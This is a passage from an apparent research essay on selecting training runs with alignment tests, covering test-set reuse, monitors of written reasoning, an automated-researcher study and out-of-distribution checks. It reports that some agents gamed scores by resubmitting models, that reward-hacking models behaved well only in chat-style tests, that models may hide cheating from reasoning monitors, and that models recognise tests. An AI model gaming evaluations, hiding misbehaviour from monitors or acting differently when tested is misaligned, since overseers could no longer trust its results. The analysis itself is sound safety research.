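One objection is that training and testing cannot be cleanly separated, because ordinary training objectives already partly measure alignment. Human raters reward answers that look honest, and developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The model has therefore already been trained on part of what a test for honest answers and refusals measures, even if the developer has never used that particular test.

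Bayes' rule applies however the developer trains:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the test will usually push the first fraction on the right towards 1, which makes a pass less informative. But it may also raise the second, because some of the behaviour the test rewards is genuinely good. In the original example, training on the test would be safer than rejecting runs if it raised the share of aligned runs above 50%, even if a pass then gave the developer no information. With the weak test and the 1% base rate, it would only have to raise the share above 2%. Training on the test would also need only one run.

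The timing of the test may also matter. Early in training, a model may not be capable of fooling a test that it could easily fool later. Rewarding honesty at that stage might make the model honest before it learns to fake honesty, though this is speculative. A badly designed test can do harm whether it is used to train models or to reject runs. If it gives higher scores to models that admit few mistakes, it will favour a model that hides its mistakes over one that reports them, and rejecting runs with it would be worse than picking one at random.

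So keeping a test out of training isn't always safer. But a developer who trains on a test can no longer use it to find out whether the share of aligned runs went up. That requires another test, one the model hasn't trained on and can't pass with the same tricks.

Safety researchers debated the same problem in 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors, often other models, to check that text for signs of cheating. The dispute was about whether to train models against these monitors. Opponents feared that a model would learn to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway, so developers would lose one of their best ways of noticing. Supporters replied that all alignment training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour. They thought that with varied enough monitors, behaving well might be easier to learn than fooling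 all of them. Many on both sides wanted to keep some monitors out of training, but they disagreed about which ones and about who should have to show that a method is safe.

### Choosing the next recipe from the last result

In practice, developers look at why a run failed and change the recipe accordingly. This is usually better than picking recipes from the list at random, because it can raise the share of aligned runs. But the changes also carry information from the test into the next model. After enough rounds, the process starts to resemble training against the test, with the developer making the adjustments.

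Whether rejecting runs that fail the test leads to a better model depends on why misaligned runs pass. Suppose that of 100 recipes, 10 produce aligned models that pass 90% of the time, 9 produce misaligned models that always pass, and 81 produce misaligned models that never pass. The first run to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer then looks for a more dependable recipe by keeping only those that pass with five different seeds, about 5.9 of the aligned recipes survive on average, along with all 9 misaligned recipes that always pass, so the chance that a surviving recipe is aligned falls to 40%. If misaligned runs instead passed only by luck, independently each time, five passes would make it nearly certain that the recipe was aligned.

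Reusing a test can also mislead a developer even when no model can fool it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data in which there was nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and randomly assigned it one of two equally likely labels. They used half the data for training and the other half as a holdout set. They kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier that took a vote among the 500 most strongly correlated with the labels in the training half. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy could only be 50%. They had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, so it was no longer an independent check.

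Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. When a result on the training data is close to the holdout result, the program only confirms the training result. When the two differ, it gives a deliberately noisy answer and deducts from a budget, and it stops answering once the budget runs out. In the same experiment, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting, though with looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires.

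Dwork and colleagues also analyse tests that return only a yes or a no, which is closer to rejecting runs. After $k$ answers there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so there are at most $2^k$ models that the developer might try next. If the test would misjudge any fixed model with probability $\beta$, the chance that it misjudges the next model is at most $2^k\beta$.

Suppose a test has $n$ independent items and misjudges a model if the score is off by more than 10 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives $\beta \le 2e^{-0.02n}$. For 200 items the bound is 3.7%, but after five earlier answers it passes 100% and guarantees nothing. For 10,000 items it stays below 5% for about 280 answers. These are worst cases, and ordinary developers will reduce the test's reliability less.

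Retraining until a run passes is much safer than the bound suggests. If the developer learns only "fail" each time, there is only one possible history before each run, in which every earlier run failed. The risk of misjudging some run therefore grows by at most $\beta$ with each run. But this applies only if nobody looks at which questions a model got wrong, which a developer would want to know before changing the training recipe. It also covers only errors caused by which questions happened to be chosen. A model that has learned the wrong objective but reliably passes this kind of question would pass a new set too.

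### Why reused tests have held up in competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a natural experiment on test reuse. Entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on the public part of a test set, but the final ranking uses a private part whose scores stay hidden until the end. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a 2014 paper, said that comparing scores on the two parts frequently revealed significant overfitting.

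In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to the public part of the test set in 120 competitions and found little. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, gains on the public part almost always came with similar gains on the private part, even in one with 35,000 submissions. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one percentage point. The five competitions with large gaps between public and private scores had other problems, such as a public test set of 90 examples or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

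Part of the explanation may be that competing models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models that make the same mistakes also get lucky on the same questions, so trying many of them is less likely to turn up one whose test score overstates its ability.

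More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined whether heavy tuning on validation scores leads to settings that do worse on new data, and found no such effect in about 60% of searches. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to see what happens when researchers choose settings using the same test on which they report results. In each of 30 repeats per type of network, they drew 30 random settings and compared the model that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

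On CIFAR-10, the two choices had the same test accuracy in 48% of repeats, nearly always because they were the same model. On a smaller set of paraphrase questions, their accuracy matched in only 13% of repeats. Choosing on the test set inflated the results, but usually by less than the variation between repeats, and it hardly changed which type of network performed best. However, Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random rather than using earlier scores to decide what to try next. Their result is therefore reassuring for picking the best of 30 models, but less so for a developer who keeps revising a training recipe.

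### Does the reassurance extend to alignment tests?

Rejecting runs with an alignment test is only partly safer than training against it. Alignment tests are often small, while the competitions that gave reassuring results had large test sets. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) presents theory suggesting that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. Alignment tests tend to return only a pass or a fail, so they lack that protection.

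Similarity between models helps less here than in a competition. If all of a developer's runs behave alike, the developer is unlikely to be fooled by a lucky score, but is also unlikely to find an aligned run among misaligned ones. The bottom row of the earlier table shows this case.

The larger problem is that Kaggle's public and private examples normally come from the same source, so a good match between scores on the two sets shows only that a score predicts performance on more examples of the same kind. A CoinRun competition with the coin at the end of every level would have shown no overfitting, even if the winner had learned only to go right. An alignment test has to predict behaviour in situations that may be unlike its questions, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently when it is being tested. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between test data and later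 data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test data.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The search covered very many recipes, ranked by safety benchmarks.

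Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the scores so far, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and submit it for scoring. Then it would start again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. Their selection score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed,

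$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

and took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the score on each, but they never saw the questions, and a monitor rejected methods that trained on benchmark data. This process was closer to a developer revising a recipe after every result than to random rejection or direct training on the test.

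Two further checks were a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw or received scores from, and an automated audit called Petri. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, and a model then grades the conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost every audit, and their held-out gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

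Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on the main score and picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice, which left Petri as the independent test.

The gains depended on using several benchmarks. When a team could see its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). A larger experiment with jailbreaks had similar results. Three teams each improved their scores on a different benchmark, but on other refusal tests their winners did about as well as the untrained model, on average. So an agent could specialize in a benchmark using only its scores, without seeing its questions.

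In the jailbreak experiment, some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more. The researchers rejected methods that made it refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking.

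| Audit score (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle, with little or none between the middle and the top. This pattern fits the idea that rising scores reflect real progress at first and then increasingly reflect luck or specialization. But the pattern is based on four methods per failure, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains stop or continue too slowly to detect.

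Luck must account for some of the winning scores. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, and each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 models each had a true accuracy of 50% on one such benchmark, with independent errors, the top one would typically score about nine percentage points above its true accuracy. Combining several benchmarks reduces this bias. The same bias affects a comparison with 28 experienced human researchers, whose best ideas scored lower than the agents' best methods on all seven failures the humans worked on. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

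Some agents tried to exploit luck. A review of their work confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One such rerun reached the top three, but none of the methods that the study reported came from cheating.

Pass/fail checks have a related weakness. A search for high scores tends to end with a model that only just passes them. The study rejected a method only if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten reported models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but still passed because the drops were within the margin of error. In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 but failed a check because it refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission that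 passed got 22 and was right at the limit.

The study didn't train any models directly on the test questions, so it can't show how much safer it was to withhold them. It also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Its final measure was itself an alignment test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so a model that had learned to satisfy that judge would look the same as one that had improved.

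Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But here they used the same audit to pick the best attempt, which may have inflated the 65%.

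## Which evaluations can tell the runs apart?

Only distinguishing inputs, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved, can show which objective a run learned. Bayes' rule shows why, and how few of them a developer may need. Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be what a run does on $n$ test inputs, treated as independent. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{intended}\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(\text{proxy}\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)} = \log\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_i\mid\text{intended})}{P(y_i\mid\text{proxy})}.$$

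When both objectives call for the same behaviour on an input, the two probabilities in the last fraction are equal and its logarithm is zero. Adding more such inputs therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a CoinRun test puts the coin in random places. An agent that goes for the coin gets it on 90% of levels, and an agent that goes right bumps into it on 20%. Each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent learned the intended objective rather than the proxy by 4.5, and each miss divides them by 8. If the odds start even, an agent that collects three coins in three levels is about 91 times as likely to have learned the intended objective as the proxy.

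Distinguishing inputs need a separate score. Suppose 20 questions in a 1,000-question test are distinguishing. A run with the intended objective gets 18 of them right, a run with the proxy gets 4, and both get about 90% of the rest. Their overall scores differ by 1.4 points, but two equally good runs typically differ by about that much by chance. The difference between 18 and 4 on the 20 distinguishing questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

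The harder problem is to find distinguishing inputs for a proxy that nobody has thought of.

### Using data from several sources

A developer can collect data from several sources, or domains, and hope that the proxy fails in at least one of them. Researchers in domain generalization do this with image classifiers, training them on some domains and testing them on one left out of training. Many papers have proposed specialised training methods to improve performance on the left-out domain.

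*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training, which just minimizes the average error. The study trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, it tried 20 random combinations of settings, then chose among the resulting models in three ways. Results on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, show how these three selection methods work when sketches are the unseen domain.

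With training-domain validation, the developer holds back a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons from training and keeps the model that does best on the held-back images. This relies on sketches being similar enough to those images for the same model to do well on both.

In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains three models with each combination of settings, leaving out a different one of the three training domains each time, and scores each model on the domain left out of its training. The developer then keeps the settings with the best average score and retrains on all three domains.

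The third option is to choose a run by its score on held-back sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, because a developer facing an unseen domain would have no labelled examples from it. They allowed each method to be tested on this data only 20 times, once per combination of settings, and don't consider oracle selection a valid way to compare methods.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns compare plain training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to find features that work the same way in every domain. Both columns come from one domain of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits.

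| How the model was chosen | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Plain training, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

The specialised methods' claimed gains mostly disappeared. No specialised method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any selection criterion. On PACS, plain training reached 85.7%, while the best earlier result with a specialised method was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, so the selection criterion wasn't the only reason. They point out that some of the specialised methods might improve with the same help. But some earlier researchers didn't explain how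 they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data.

An average over seven datasets can hide how a network does on one of them, such as Colored MNIST. The network has to sort digits into two classes, and colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that classifies by shape can't get much more than 75% right. Classifying by colour gets an average of 85% right across the first two domains.

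When researchers trained on those two domains and chose models by training-domain validation, every method scored about 10% on the third, as a network that follows colour would. When they chose from the same 20 combinations of settings by accuracy on the third domain itself, IRM reached 65.2%. IRM had therefore produced models that mostly ignored colour, but they weren't selected under training-domain validation. Someone comparing the methods under training-domain validation would conclude that IRM had no benefit here, while someone selecting on the third domain would find it more than twice as accurate as plain training.

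Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse overall than training-domain validation, although it seems better suited to detecting a proxy. Plain training's average is 3.2 points lower with it, but only 0.8 points lower when Colored MNIST is excluded. Colored MNIST probably accounts for so much of the gap because it had only two training domains. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 10% in the other, a network trained on either learns a colour rule that fails on the other. Settings under which the network learns very little then get the best average score, and the chosen models did score close to the 50% expected from guessing.

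Extra domains help only if the proxy fails in one of them. If colour is a good guide in both training domains, leaving one out doesn't expose a run that relies on colour. Similarly, a developer could divide the CoinRun levels by scenery and leave out one kind at a time, but the coin would still be at the end of every level.

### When a higher score goes with worse results elsewhere

Colored MNIST is artificial, but it makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a network follows colour on a share $w$ of images and shape on the others, and colour gives the right answer with probability $c$. Its accuracy is

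$$0.75\,(1-w) + c\,w.$$

On the training domains $c = 0.85$, so accuracy is $0.75 + 0.10w$. On the reversed domain $c = 0.10$, so accuracy is $0.75 - 0.65w$. A network that scores one point higher on the training domains therefore scores 6.5 points lower on the reversed one. A developer who picks the top scorer on the training domains keeps the network that relies most on colour.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real data. Several studies had found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also do better on other data, and one large study reported never seeing the opposite. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the opposite in Camelyon17, where a classifier must label microscope images of tissue from several hospitals as tumour or normal.

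The researchers took ten networks pre-trained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds. Within nearly every network, more passes tended to raise accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals changed only slightly, and the pattern was sometimes visible only on close inspection. It became much clearer when the researchers added classifiers trained to differ from each other. As accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased among these classifiers, accuracy on the new one first rose and then fell.

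When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they compared too narrow a range of models. In one benchmark, for example, researchers found no correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy elsewhere, but they had tuned every method for the highest in-distribution accuracy. This gave them 98–99% for every method and discarded the models that could have shown a correlation.

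In four of five further datasets, the researchers found that higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on other data, to varying degrees. One was Waterbirds, where a classifier must tell water birds from land birds and most of the birds appear against a matching background. Each run showed a clear trade-off between the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy and the one with the best accuracy on other data, so a developer who stopped training at the highest in-distribution accuracy would have kept a worse model for new conditions.

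Teney and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that adding a feature whose relation to the answer changes can lower the error on the original data and raise it on other data. This is the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues described. The proof doesn't show that the trade-off is common, and Teney and colleagues say its frequency is hard to estimate. The trade-off can sometimes be avoided, because methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten their best Camelyon17 results on both the training hospitals and new ones.

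Later studies of larger models suggest the same conclusion, though none repeats the experiment. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, to answer questions about pictures, using data with varying shares of pictures that contain misleading cues. As the share rose, both models got better at unfamiliar kinds of misleading picture and worse at ordinary pictures. An average score over both could therefore favour versions trained on a higher or a lower share, depending on the mix of pictures in the test. The study varied the data rather than the seed, so it isn't direct evidence about choosing between runs of the same recipe.

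The same problem can affect the models that do the scoring. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that judge answers about images and found that they had learned shortcuts that used only the text. These shortcuts worked on data from the same source as the training data but failed on data from other sources. A corrected training method raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%. A developer who tested such a reward model only on familiar data would have little reason to doubt its rankings.

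Several algorithms are designed to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for example by measuring how often models agree with one another. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets where a misleading attribute is strongly tied to the label, which is where a model is most likely to have learned a proxy. Testing one category of PACS at a time removed that tie, and the algorithms then ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

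### Searching for inputs on which models disagree

Developers can look for inputs that distinguish the runs without first guessing the proxy. They train several models that fit the training data equally well but use different features, then find inputs where the models disagree. If one model classifies animals by shape and another by background, they will disagree about a cow in the desert.

Training with different seeds may not provide enough variety. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, built images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one tile was enough to give the right answer in training, but in each of four tests only one tile, different each time, was still useful. Eight ordinarily trained models all learned the easiest rule, which was to use the digit. The best of them scored 99.8% when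 the digit was the useful tile, but about 50%, the same as guessing, on each of the other three tests.

The researchers then penalized models for using the same features. An input gradient shows how a model's output would respond to small changes in each part of the input. For models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty was

$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\ \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles and one when they are parallel. By itself this mostly produced models that relied on different single pixels. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. With eight models and some fine-tuning, the best model for each tile scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, about as high as models trained directly on the test domains.

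*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a simpler procedure that also chooses among the models. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, so a single training run gives several classifiers.

1. Collect labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which the model will work.
2. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled data.
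3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled inputs. An optional extra term stops a head from giving every input the same label.
4. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree about them.
5. Ask a person to label the few inputs at the top of the list.
6. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

For step 3, Lee and colleagues minimize the mutual information between each pair of heads,

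$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head could just reverse the other's answers while using the same feature. Reversed answers are completely predictable from the originals, so their mutual information is high.

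The researchers tested this on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every water bird in the training data was on water and every land bird on land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handled worst. An ensemble of two ordinarily trained models reached 34.8%. Using steps 4 to 6 to choose between two such models gave 36.0%, while the full procedure, with 16 labels, reached 82.4%.

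The 36.0% matters most to a developer with a set of finished runs. The developer can run them all on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and read the cases where they disagree. This takes little effort, and it would have separated Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, some of which looked for red and others for green. It would have shown little difference among the CoinRun agents, which all moved to the right. Runs can agree because they have all learned the same proxy, so agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

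The full procedure can fail too. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, which is little better than guessing on a two-way choice. The best of the older methods in the comparison reached 81.1%, but the researchers had given those methods an advantage by tuning them with labels that identified the groups. When the researchers tuned on average accuracy instead, the same older method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

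The procedure also depends on having the right unlabelled data. If no bird in the pool is on the wrong background, the bird and background rules make the same predictions there, so the data can't separate the heads. DivDis also requires every head to fit the training labels closely, which makes sense if the intended rule fits them as well as the proxy does. In Colored MNIST, shape predicts the training labels with 75% accuracy and colour with 85%, so this requirement would favour colour over shape, the intended rule. The procedure therefore suits underspecification better than structural conflict.

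Finally, someone has to know the right answer. This is easy for a picture of a cow in the desert, but if two language models give different advice on a long engineering problem, a reviewer may prefer the more persuasive answer even if it is wrong. Both studies used classifiers with a few possible labels. Extending this to agents that take many steps would require a way to measure disagreement between whole sequences of actions, and a minor difference at the start could make two otherwise similar runs look very different.

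### Does a run that passes one stress test pass another?

If a stress test separates the runs, keeping the run that does best on it is useful only if the result carries over to other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, asked the easier question of whether a run's result holds up on more inputs of the same kind.

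Researchers trained ten small networks with different seeds to classify handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. They measured each network's certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change below a set size would alter the network's answer. Among the digit networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. With the limit set at one particular size, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

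To see whether the most robust seeds were just lucky, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves of 50 and compared each network's results on them. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 at every size of change they tried. For the Mars pictures, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834.

Le and Cao warn against choosing the most robust seed, partly because it may not stay ahead on new data. Their digit results suggest that it would stay ahead, at least on images from the same source. The Mars results are harder to interpret. The 0.311 is the lowest of six correlations, and with only ten networks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The correlation could also be low because 50 images are too few to measure differences between fairly similar networks.

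The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to decide how long a test should be, gives a sense of scale. If two tests of equal length correlate at $r$ across the same networks, and both become $k$ times as long with more questions of the same kind, the expected correlation is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.311$, raising the correlation to 0.9 would take tests about 20 times as long, or roughly 1,000 images each. So the low Mars figure, even if accurate, could reflect short tests rather than a kind of robustness that doesn't carry over. Longer tests wouldn't show whether a run that resists small changes to an image also copes with a new camera.

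The Camelyon17 dataset has two sets of images from unfamiliar hospitals, one for validation and one for the final test. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained varied classifiers and found large improvements on both sets, but usually from different models. The best accuracy was 88.4% on the validation hospitals and 82.5% on the test hospitals, compared with 84.9% and 68.4% for plain training. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on the validation hospitals would typically have missed the best one for the test hospitals.

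A small amount of labelled data from the test hospital would have been enough to tell the runs apart. Accuracy on a held-back 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set.

Correlations between stress tests can also be misleading when the candidates are checkpoints from one run. As training goes on, a model usually gets better at most things, so scores on two tests may rise together even if the tests have nothing else in common. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) deals with this by removing the part of each score that ordinary performance explains. For two stress tests $A$ and $B$ and an ordinary test $I$, the standard formula for this partial correlation is

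$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two stress tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.9 with the ordinary test. Their partial correlation, controlling for the ordinary score, is about −0.05. Among checkpoints with the same ordinary score, the result on one stress test would then barely help predict the result on the other.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict on language models

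Language models have the same problem when their behavior depends more on a test's format than on its subject. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic examined models that had learned reward hacking in production training environments. After safety training on chat-style prompts, a model looked aligned in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tests, where it used tools to carry out tasks. A developer who ranked candidates by the chat tests could have kept a model that was unsafe as an agent.

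One explanation is that the model had learned to behave well in conversations rather than in general. If so, even a chat question about sabotage wouldn't show which objective a model had learned, because a model with either one would answer it well. The agentic tests were informative because they measured behavior outside the kind of conversations used in safety training.

Developers also have to decide how to count cheating. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, the same attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

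Whether an evaluation counts cheated tasks as passes can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose run A completes 60% of tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest, while run B completes 70% honestly and never cheats. Run A leads 80% to 70% if cheated tasks count as passes, but trails 60% to 70% if they count as failures.

| How the developer counts cheating | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| As a success | 80% | 70% |
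| As a failure | 60% | 70% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 75% | 70% |

Leaving out the attempts with cheating favours run A. If a run cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, excluding those attempts removes its likely failures and keeps its successes. Counting cheating as failure avoids that problem, provided the developer can detect it. A run that hides its cheating well would still have an advantage, so the developer should report the rate of detected cheating next to the success rate and check a sample of successes by hand.

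Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that the rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. This could make later checkpoints look better than they are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. The same rise in awareness would lower its measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though the model would behave no better in real use.

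Real models may not follow this pattern. A model that suspects a test might treat the situation as a game and behave worse, which would make later checkpoints look too bad. Excluding cases where the model shows awareness of the test would help somewhat, but a model can recognize a test without showing it. The remaining cases may also be the less suspicious-looking ones, which might tempt the model less. It would be fairer to give every checkpoint tasks that closely resemble real use, and check that the checkpoints recognize them as tests about equally often.

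## Can a model's internals show which objective it learned?

Behavioural tests depend on finding the right inputs, but a developer can also examine each model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If these showed which objective each model had learned, the developer could choose between runs without first guessing the proxy.

### Clusters of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues had tested for word overlap. They used linear interpolation, which mixes two models' weights in a chosen proportion. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two runs, the mixtures are

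$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Each mixture is a working model with a loss of its own. If the loss rises partway between the two runs, there is a loss barrier between them, and its height is

$$\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

If two runs each have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. Juneja and colleagues tested mixtures in steps of a tenth on 512 held-out sentence pairs. They defined the distance between two runs as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then grouped runs that were close together.

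The runs fell into two clusters. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the HANS pairs that expose the word-overlap shortcut.

| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Runs in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Runs in the larger one took account of grammar but tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any grammatical unit of the first sentence as true. This shortcut fails on "If the judge resigned, the senator left", which doesn't imply "The judge resigned". Runs that did well on such pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, probably because they hadn't learned the grammar that the shortcut requires. So the clusters separated runs using two different shortcuts, and neither cluster had learned the intended rule.

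A developer who knows which cluster each run belongs to can test a few runs from each cluster and roughly predict how the rest will behave, which could reduce the labelling needed. But accuracy on word-overlap pairs still had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster, so the final candidates would need their own tests.

The developer would also need labelled stress tests to tell which cluster is better. In another experiment, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Barriers separated one model from all the others, and that model did better than any of them on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Excluding outliers would have helped with the BERT runs on MNLI but would have rejected the best model here.

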